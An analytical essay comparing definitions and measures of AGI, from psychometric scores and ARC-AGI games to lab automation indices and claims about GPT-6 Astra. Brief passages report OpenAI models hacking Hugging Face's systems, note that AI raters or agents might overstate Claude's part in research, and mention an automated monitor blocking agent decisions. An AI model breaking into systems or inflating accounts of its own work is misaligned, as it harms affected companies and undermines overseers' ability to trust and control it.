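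The 2026 framework also changes the comparison group, from the skilled adults of the 2023 grid to a cross-section of adults who finished secondary school. Suppose lawyers make up 1% of that sample and all of them know more law than anyone else in it. A system that knows slightly less law than the worst lawyer beats 99% of the sample but none of the skilled adults. The 2026 choice makes sense for faculties that almost everyone has, such as attention, but less sense for the specialist knowledge of law, medicine and finance that Burnell and colleagues also list under memory.

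### An AGI score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of more than a century of research into how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory and visual processing beneath it, and narrow abilities such as recalling a story at the bottom. Nearly all the main clinical intelligence tests now follow it to some degree.

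The definition has ten domains, each worth 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues divided the points among narrower abilities and scored two OpenAI models:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
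| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The two models score the same on long-term memory retrieval and storage, despite the large difference in their totals. Retrieval covers what a model already knows. Both models got 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas and words fluently, and none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts. Storage covers what a model retains from recent experience, tested with questions such as what a user discussed yesterday, what the main conflict was in a film shown last weekend, or what was on a grocery list. Neither model earned a point for storage.

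Developers often work around this weakness by giving a model a search tool or a very long text to read at the start of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues call these methods "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Long inputs take a lot of computation and, they argue, fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that a real solution might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

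Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, so an agent that kept good notes could earn credit for memory. This seems the better approach if AGI is about what a system can do, because the method it uses to remember shouldn't matter if it works. But the notes have to work in hard cases too. Someone who writes down everything about a colleague but never gets better at working with her has stored information without learning much from it.

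The two lists also include different abilities. Speed makes up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score and includes reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also count metacognition, attention and social cognition as faculties, while Hendrycks and colleagues have no domain for any of them and spread social skills across several others. A system could therefore improve a good deal on one list and hardly at all on the other.

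Hendrycks and colleagues designed the tests so that anyone can apply them by hand and publish a score, but later scores are hard to find. In August 2026, their website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In October 2025 they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, and without newer scores there is no good way to tell how much closer models have come.

### How the average changes the result

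The total is a simple average of ten percentages. A geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root, gives far less credit to an uneven system. Three invented systems show the difference:

| Invented system | Simple average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100% in nine domains, 0% in memory storage | 90% | 0% |
| 100% in nine domains, 1% in memory storage | 90.1% | 63% |
| 80% in all ten domains | 80% | 80% |

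The system with no memory is closer to AGI than the balanced one by simple average, but it scores 0% by geometric mean. The geometric mean, however, is too sensitive to scores near zero. As the second row shows, one percentage point of memory, which could come from a few lucky answers, raises the score from 0% to 63%.

The total also depends on the weights. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other domains shared the remaining 70%, the first system's average would fall from 90% to 70%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable. They give almost the same example, warning that a system with a 90% score and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

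Strictly, they call a system AGI only at 100%. The choice of average doesn't matter at that threshold, because each of these averages reaches 100% only when every domain does. But scoring 100% requires mastering everything tested, including calculus, music and rapid reactions, and many well-educated adults would presumably fall short. If the pass mark drops to a level that real people reach, say 85%, the first invented system passes on the simple average but fails on the geometric mean.

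Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing a single average. For scores s₁ to sₙ, he uses the family

M(p) = ((1/n) Σ sᵢ^p)^(1/p).

M(p) is the simple average when p is 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Lower values of p penalise weak domains even more. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On an early version of the scores, in which GPT-5 had 58%, his method gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

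This range of p is a choice too. Fourati also replaces zeros with one millionth to keep the calculation from breaking down, which is the only reason GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% in his results and not zero. Replacing them with 1% instead would give the same profile a score of about 39%. Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic because GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version of the model, scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. This is weak support, because the two percentages measure different things and could be close by chance.

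### Whether human test theory fits machines

Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a few tests because human abilities are correlated. People who do well on vocabulary tend to do well on puzzles. Psychologists usually measure this by finding the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that in people this sum typically explains 40–60% of the variation. He points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to these correlations, not to the number of things someone can do.

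He looked for the same pattern in 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025, treating each model as a test-taker and each of 14 benchmarks as a test. Scores on different benchmarks rose and fell together. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variation, a much larger share than in people.

Krakauer gives several explanations for this pattern that don't require models to have a strong general ability. The models in the sample are successive products, each built to beat the last, so later ones do better at everything. Similarly, children's shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. The models also train on overlapping data, and laboratories optimise them for known benchmarks.

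Krakauer also grouped the models by period. On four benchmarks, the main factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. He suggests that skill at long searches for an answer may be separating from breadth of recall, but says the last group, which has only four models, is too small to confirm a second factor. With four models, the main factor must explain at least a third of the variation even if the tests have nothing in common, so 64% is weaker evidence of a shared factor than it appears.

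More fundamentally, a theory of human intelligence may not transfer to machines because researchers built it from differences between people. An ability that everyone has to the same degree doesn't show up in the data. For example, almost every healthy adult can remember this morning's conversation, so testing this ability would hardly help to rank them, but it may be among the most informative tests for a language model. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by including such tasks. Even so, a good score on a human test may be weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's. Morris and colleagues had already warned that researchers should check whether psychological tests are valid for machines before using them as benchmarks.

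### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to any definition that counts skills. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. As Krakauer summarises the argument, benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data. If two programs started with the same knowledge and now play chess equally well, but one needed 500 practice games and the other 50 million, Chollet would call the first more intelligent.

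The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, therefore defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that the reasoning models of the time were strong mainly in fields where they had plenty of knowledge and software could check their answers exactly, such as programming. On this view, a laboratory could satisfy OpenAI's charter without achieving AGI, by paying to train a system in one occupation after another. The difference might not matter to an employer until the work changed and the system had to learn new skills.

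Chollet designed his first test, ARC-AGI-1, so that prior training couldn't substitute for learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be, for instance, that scattered blocks fall to the bottom. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and shapes have an inside and an outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

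Training larger models on more text, the usual method, did little to raise scores on the test. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, a method that does not show efficient learning. Scores improved substantially in 2024 with programs that trained on each puzzle's examples during the test and with OpenAI's first reasoning models. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but more steps per puzzle. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the original puzzles.

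Laboratories could still get round the design by having a model generate new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones, for millions of rounds. Each test puzzle would still be new, but it would closely resemble puzzles the model had practised. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this had happened with both earlier tests, perhaps unintentionally. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the colour names that ARC assigns to numbers, such as green for 3, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC material in training, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

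### ARC-AGI-3: learning a game without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced static puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, can use at most five keys, an undo button and a click, and receives no instructions or stated goal. It has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, while later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

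The designers also tried to measure novelty. If a single program could solve two of the games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, they took this as a sign that the games were too similar. They also ran random play for up to a million steps to make sure nobody could pass the later levels by luck.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. *Schema* (2026), a paper that tests an agent on the public games, explains that the scoring compares the agent with people playing for the first time and gives later levels more weight. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets roughly a quarter of the credit for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets about 1%. There are 25 public games, and the organisers keep another 110 in two restricted sets so that developers can't train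 on them.

Counting actions is a simple way to compare people with machines, but it covers only part of what Chollet means by efficiency. The count excludes reasoning between moves, so an agent can spend hours of computation on a choice that takes a person two seconds. It also excludes training, so a model that had practised on ten million invented games could look like a fast learner on the next one. The restricted games reduce this problem only to the extent that they differ from games a laboratory can invent. *ARC-AGI-3* presents the focus on actions as a deliberate simplification.

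How the designers choose the games also affects what a low score means. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's earlier technical report, describes every ARC test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Choosing tasks that are hard for current systems helps reveal what they lack, but it will make them look weaker than a random sample of human tasks would. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve every game, but that doesn't mean any one person could solve them all. Frontier systems scored below 1% when the benchmark was released, though newer models have since scored far higher.

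ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games make the same demands as real tasks, including novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. That is plausible, but the games involve no language, other people or specialist knowledge, and most of them take a person only a few minutes. A system that couldn't learn them efficiently would clearly lack something that people have, but learning them efficiently wouldn't show that it could learn a trade over several months.

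A system beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches human efficiency on average across the private games, but the foundation does not treat that as proof of AGI. It sees the tests as measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, and expects to write new ones as that gap changes. Taken literally, this means a system becomes AGI when nobody can devise a task that people learn more efficiently than the system does, and no finite series of tests could confirm that. Morris and colleagues would accept less evidence, and once a system has passed most of a large benchmark, including new tasks that testers keep adding, they would treat any undiscovered failures as too unusual to matter in practice.

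## Replacing the single milestone with named capabilities

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI", which he finds imprecise and too associated with hype and science fiction. Other critics reject the milestone along with the word, because they doubt that any one threshold separates AI that transforms society from AI that doesn't. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to report progress on a narrower capability, automating their own research.

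### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), gave powerful AI six properties, some of which would be much easier to test than others.

| Property | What a tester could check |
|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Proofs of unsolved theorems and difficult software, but hardly the merit of a novel |
| Has every interface a remote worker has, and uses them with more skill than the most capable people | Whether the interfaces exist; the skill would need contests with top performers |
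| Works alone for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary | Success rates on tasks of known length |
| Has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment | Trials on specified equipment |
| Can run as millions of copies, at roughly 10–100 times human speed | Computing capacity and response times |
| Copies can work separately or together | Group projects compared with solo ones |

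Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His essay predicts what such AI could do for medicine, the economy and other fields in the five to ten years after it meets his definition. He wrote the definition to support that forecast, which may be why he sets no thresholds and doesn't say whether a system with five of the six properties would count.

Speed is the easiest property to check. Amodei estimates that the models of 2024 already worked at 10–100 times human speed. The number of copies is the available computing power divided by what one copy needs, so whether a model counts as powerful AI depends on its owner's computing power. The same weights would qualify in a huge data centre but not in a small one. Counting copies is reasonable for predicting effects, since a million researchers change more than one does, but it is an odd way to classify a model.

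Testers can measure how long a system works alone, but current tests can't yet measure weeks of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. METR added that this was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks.

The comparison with Nobel Prize winners is the hardest to interpret. It could mean the system beats leading physicists at physics and leading novelists at fiction. It could also mean the system beats a typical laureate at most subjects, which is far easier, because a laureate in chemistry may be a poor programmer. Mathematics, programming and engineering, three of the fields Amodei lists, have no Nobel Prize.

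Anthropic's later statements changed the forecast and the wording. The essay said powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, and attributed this view to the essay. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the submission, in which the system only has to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners. In January 2026, Amodei returned to his original definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* and, according to Fortune (2026), wrote that powerful AI might arrive within one to two years. The Redwood essay disputes Anthropic's forecast, but it first had to work out what would make the forecast right or wrong.

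### "Superintelligence" at Meta and Microsoft

Meta and Microsoft have switched to the term "superintelligence", which sounds more demanding than AGI. In his July 2025 open letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that everyone should have a superintelligence that helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with companies that would use the technology centrally to automate all valuable work. The letter discusses who should control superintelligence but does not define the level of ability a system must reach.

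Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* in November 2025. He wants advanced systems that serve people and stay within limits, and he favours those aimed at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. In Google DeepMind's grid, a program that only diagnosed illness, but did so better than any doctor, would be a narrow Superhuman system like AlphaFold, not AGI. Microsoft could therefore announce a medical superintelligence without having built AGI, although most people would assume that AGI comes first.

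### Arguments against any single definition

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the case against "AGI", arguing that the usual one-sentence definitions don't name a definite property. "Human-level intelligence" has no fixed reference point, because people differ and nobody has agreed which tasks count. No system can "solve any problem", because some problems have no general solution, such as predicting whether any given program will ever stop. A definition that leaves those problems out depends entirely on which problems remain. "Able to learn anything" fails because all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every conceivable pattern in data, so a method that is good at some patterns must be bad at others.

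Majumdar therefore writes the claim as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). System A is AGI only relative to a set of tasks T, the frequency μ with which each task comes up, a scoring rule Π and a budget B of time, computation and tools. It then has to meet nine conditions. The one for breadth is

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

which means that on a task τ drawn at random, the system must score at least θ with a probability of at least 1 − δ. To show that AGI is relative, Majumdar takes one task that the system does well and one that it does badly. A tester who sets only the task it does well will pass it, and a tester who sets only the other will fail it.

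The same proof works for "can program" or "can do research", so it is a reason to publish the list of tasks with any such claim, not a reason to prefer narrower terms to AGI. Majumdar also says that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can overturn a verdict, but his theorem covers only changes larger than δ, the failure rate that the definition tolerates. As in any exam, a verdict is fragile when the score is near the pass mark. Suppose a system must succeed on 95% of tasks. If it succeeds on 99%, it still passes until someone replaces about 4% of the tasks with ones it can't do. If it succeeds on 95.1%, replacing about 0.1% is enough to make it fail.

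*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) attributes the dispute over what "AGI" means more to values than to missing details. It draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who described "essentially contested" concepts in politics, art and morality. Competent speakers never stop disputing such terms, because applying one both describes a thing and judges it. Aguilera Briones finds several of these features in "AGI", though he leaves open whether it meets all of Gallie's conditions. He concludes that better evidence about what models can do won't end the dispute by itself. In 2023, for example, researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Their critics largely agreed with them about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

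Aguilera Briones also tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definitions. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under Google DeepMind's levels, the psychometric approach and Chollet's definition based on learning efficiency, and the result under the economic definition was unclear. He chose the definitions and scored the claim himself, so the exercise illustrates his method but doesn't validate it.

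However, plain ambiguity would produce the same split. If one person uses "AGI" to mean the ability to do paid work and another uses it to mean speed of learning, both can be right once they say which they mean. The argument probably continues because the unqualified label brings more money and prestige than "AGI in the economic sense" would. If so, the incentive to claim the label is a bigger obstacle than the concept itself.

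In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AGI as a milestone and contrast it with the atomic bomb. A working bomb made sense as the goal of the Manhattan Project because an explosion is unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They expect that AGI won't be obvious when it arrives and, because earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread, won't change the world quickly. Like Morris and colleagues, they object that definitions based on economic effects depend on deployment. Whether AI outperforms medical researchers, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They add that definitions based on test scores encourage developers to train for the test. They conclude that a company's declaration that it has built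 AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to act.

This claim is too strong as a description of existing agreements, because OpenAI's Charter attaches a consequence to AGI, as did its former terms with Microsoft. It is more persuasive as advice about what future agreements should depend on.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which belongs to a system, from power, which depends on the access people give it. Amodei's definition mixes the two. Proving a theorem is a capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments also require permission, which people can refuse. The distinction is useful, but a capable enough system may take access that nobody gave it, and refusals get harder to enforce as models get better at breaking into computers. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training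 after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Defenders of "AGI" can reply that people often plan around vague terms. Californians prepare for "the Big One" without agreeing on how strong an earthquake must be to qualify. The term "AGI" has also drawn researchers, money and political attention to a possibility that would be easy to ignore if it were split into thirty technical questions. Regulators and courts work with contested terms too, such as the "reasonable care" required by negligence law, which no statute could define for every case.

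Californians use "the Big One" to talk about a future major earthquake, but engineers design buildings to withstand the forces specified in building codes. "Reasonable care" works as a legal standard because judges apply it to particular facts and later courts follow their rulings. "AGI" has no court or body of precedent to settle its meaning. The term can therefore serve as a heading for plans, but a contract or law that takes effect at AGI needs either a more specific condition or someone with the authority to decide whether AGI has been reached.

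### OpenAI's research intern and researcher

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors that speed up the next round. They doubt that it would lead to unlimited acceleration, but they want early-warning systems for it. They also point out that definitions of AGI don't capture it, since a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being AGI. Their argument about slow adoption is weaker here, because a laboratory can start using its own model the day it works. It therefore makes sense to track automated research separately. Company safety policies set thresholds for it, and some proposals would add waiting periods before each round of self-improvement.

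OpenAI has named two targets, an automated research intern and an automated researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) traces them to October 2025, when Sam Altman set deadlines of September 2026 for the intern and March 2028 for the researcher. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first deadline, by its own measurements. It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, "enabling iterative improvements".

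The intern definition is more precise than the charter's definition of AGI because it specifies the kind of work, its length and the human role. But it doesn't give a success rate or set a limit on human help, and OpenAI judged the result itself. The researcher definition is looser because OpenAI attaches no test to it. It also includes a human supervisor, so reaching this target would not necessarily mean that AI was improving itself without people.

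OpenAI's evidence mostly concerns how much its staff use agents. By mid-August, its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, whereas before June agents had worked fewer total hours than humans. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. As eWeek points out, the ratio of 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent can spend eight hours on something a person would finish in one, or on something nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

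OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, a person had to intervene at least once. This is compatible with working "under human direction", although four to eight hours is well short of a few days. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

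The word "intern" may suggest more than the definition includes. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks (*Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*, 2026). But laboratories also take on interns to find and train future researchers, and a list of finished tasks leaves out that part of an intern's value.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) suspects that recursive self-improvement is OpenAI's "new AGI". He has a point, since OpenAI refers to "full" recursive self-improvement without saying how anyone would recognise it.

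### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic measures the same trend as a share of its work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) introduces an index of how much of its research and development (R&D) Claude performs. As Raj, in *AI is now building AI* (2026), explains, the index uses a scale of automation levels (AL) from the research organisation Epoch AI:

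- AL0: AI plays no part.
- AL3, "collaborates": AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, "leads": AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI works fully autonomously.

AL1 and AL2 cover smaller contributions. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), an AL5 system would, without human involvement, identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution.

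The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3. None had reached AL5. "Leads" is weaker than it sounds, because a person still sets the task and supervises the work.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models as raters. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and that the field has no standard method. A Claude model might give other Claude models too much credit. But a constant bias can't account for the rise to 26%, because February's share was under 1%. If the rater had wrongly credited Claude with leading 5% of the tasks that people led, that share would have been about 5% or higher. A bias that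 changed over time could account for the rise, for instance if Anthropic switched raters or if agents began writing more of the records and overstated their own part.

Even an accurate share can mislead. If many tasks are just below AL4, a slight improvement in the model moves them all across the line at once, so the share can jump while ability rises gradually. The share can also rise because the total amount of work grows. Suppose people lead 74 projects, and Claude then makes it practical to run another 26, which it leads, that nobody would have attempted before. Claude now leads 26% of the projects, although people still lead 74.

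The share also doesn't translate directly into faster progress. If AI speeds up a fraction p of a process by a factor of k, and the steps have to happen in sequence, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. If p is the 26% of working time that AI leads, and AI does that part instantly, the process becomes only 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% takes as long as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Anthropic has run into this limit. As Claude wrote more of the code, human review of that code became the bottleneck.

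Large effects could come before AL5, though, because AI that only collaborates may still make people much faster across most of their work. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published by the research organisation GovAI, proposes measures that don't depend on rating each task, such as how researchers spend their time and what share of the budget goes to capital instead of labour. These measures are easier to audit, although capital's share could also rise because chips have become more expensive.

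### What a named capability leaves out

Outsiders have little to check these figures against. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic has let METR study its research from inside. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. This problem is worse for a narrow capability than for AGI in general, because measuring how a laboratory does its research draws on trade secrets, while anyone can test a public model.

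A measure of automation also doesn't measure control, so Anthropic publishes figures on oversight beside the index. In August, its automatic monitor blocked roughly 21,000 or more agent decisions, about one in 47,000 of more than a billion. That count doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed. Anthropic also reports that about 6% of the computing power used for AI R&D went to safety work in a sample week in July, though it warns that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

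Automated research is also only one ability. A model could speed up AI development enormously and still be unable to look after a patient or learn an unfamiliar trade, so the measure is a poor guide to the effects on jobs that made people care about AGI. It doesn't cover other dangerous abilities, such as hacking, either. Companies and governments that give up the single milestone will need to name several capabilities and keep adding to the list, because they can't set a threshold for a capability they haven't named.

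## Whether current systems count as AGI: one model under each definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president suggested that AGI had arrived with it. OpenAI pretrained the model on more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), its largest training run so far. Astra's main new ability is using a computer as a person does, with the screen, mouse and keyboard, so it doesn't need special software to connect to each program. Whether Astra counts as AGI depends on which of the main definitions is used, and nobody seems to have tested it against some of them.

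### What OpenAI and others claimed

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. But The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) relays a Washington Post story in which Brockman says Astra qualifies. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an opinion article, says OpenAI never made the claim.

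OpenAI made no formal declaration of AGI, so the claim is one executive's opinion. When asked at the briefing whether OpenAI was making such a declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Gizmodo also quotes his prediction that people will look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", which nobody can check yet.

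Under OpenAI's earlier terms with Microsoft, its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would have ended once OpenAI reached AGI, so Microsoft would have had a strong financial reason to dispute a declaration. According to the newsletter techtrenches.dev, the companies changed the terms on 27 April 2026 so that the payments run through 2030 regardless of technical progress. Brockman's claim therefore has no effect on the payments.

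Brockman's estimate has moved quickly. Earlier in 2026, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he considered himself "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. His public remarks don't make clear whether he found Astra unusually impressive or relaxed his standard.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly said on a podcast days before the launch that AGI was "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hermes, 2026, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*). Hermes posts from an account named "hermes-bot", so the quotation needs a better source. The most likely one is Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, an interview whose topics included "reaching AGI". Its release date, 1 September, fits the two-day gap in Hermes' headline, but the wording is unconfirmed.

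Altman expressed a similar view in August 2025, when he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", partly because the nature of work keeps changing (Newsio, 2025). He still uses the term when it suits him. Axios (2026) reports that at a preview for customers, he predicted that Astra would be the first model to invent new things in a way that matters, and called this "a very AGI-like thing".

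Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was less guarded and posted that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia sells the GPUs that laboratories train on, and the same post advertised another 400,000 of them. Huang had said earlier in the year that AGI existed, but by the low standard of an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

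The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects such claims, and Expansión reported in September 2026 that he disputes that Astra is AGI. In a 2025 lecture he called large language models "deeply flawed imitators", and he argues that the gains from larger models and more data are an observed trend that has begun to fade. Astra's large improvements over OpenAI's previous best model are hard to reconcile with a trend that had already faded, though OpenAI changed more than the size of the training run. Most definitions of AGI deliberately leave out the separate question of whether a model imitates or understands.

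### Economic performance: good at tasks, unproven at jobs

GDPval is the closest thing OpenAI has to a test of its charter definition, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) points out that the launch materials contain no GDPval score. The omission doesn't mean that Astra did badly, since OpenAI may have thought the test had little left to measure after GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of its comparisons with professionals. But it leaves Brockman's claim without the most relevant evidence.

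Other tests supply only some of the missing evidence. Astra passed 42.6% of the professional tasks on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. On AutomationBench, one of the tests OpenAI did publish, it scored 41.4, up from 13.3 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Remote Labor Index leaderboard has no score for Astra, and the best model there, Fable 5, completed only 15.8% of the freelance projects.

Astra might do better than Fable 5 on those projects, because many of them require design software that earlier agents could hardly operate. OpenAI says Astra can lay out a circuit board in KiCad, build a 3D city in Unity, and animate a car transmission in FreeCAD and Blender. These examples come from the company itself and don't show how often Astra succeeds at such tasks.

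OpenAI also reports that Astra beats its predecessor on software engineering tasks at roughly 57% lower cost per completed task. Cost per completed task is a better measure than price per token, since a model with cheap tokens can cost more if it needs many attempts. However, the figure seems to leave out the cost of checking and redoing work. In the GDPval study, the time spent on checking and redoing work removed most of GPT-5's speed advantage.

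High scores on tasks may also overstate AI's effect on finished work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads.

Amdahl's law shows how this could happen. Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. The whole process then becomes

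1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3

times as fast. The 36% is simply the share that would reconcile the two findings, and it relies on the highest estimate for coding activity. But it is believable for a job that also involves deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and fixing what breaks. Another possibility is that some of the extra code was never worth writing. The weak response in downloads suggests a further limit, because more software doesn't create more people who want it.

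The study appeared the day before Astra did, so it describes the effects of older tools. It also doesn't show that AI writes worse code than programmers do. It is relevant to the charter because "work" could mean writing the code or delivering a product that people use, and a system can be far better at one than the other.

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, has tried Astra. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that it is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. His experience partly supports Brockman if "outperform" includes speed, but not if it means doing better work.

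Astra fails the charter's test if all paid work counts, because it has no body, and no one has shown that it can do nursing or roofing. If only desk work counts, test results so far don't show that it can outperform people in most jobs without someone checking its work.

### Cognitive range: high scores in the wrong places

In Google DeepMind's grid, ChatGPT counted as "Emerging AGI" in 2023. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that AGI arrived with language models. He separates how general a system is from how well it performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. On this view, Astra is obviously AGI, and so were much weaker models.

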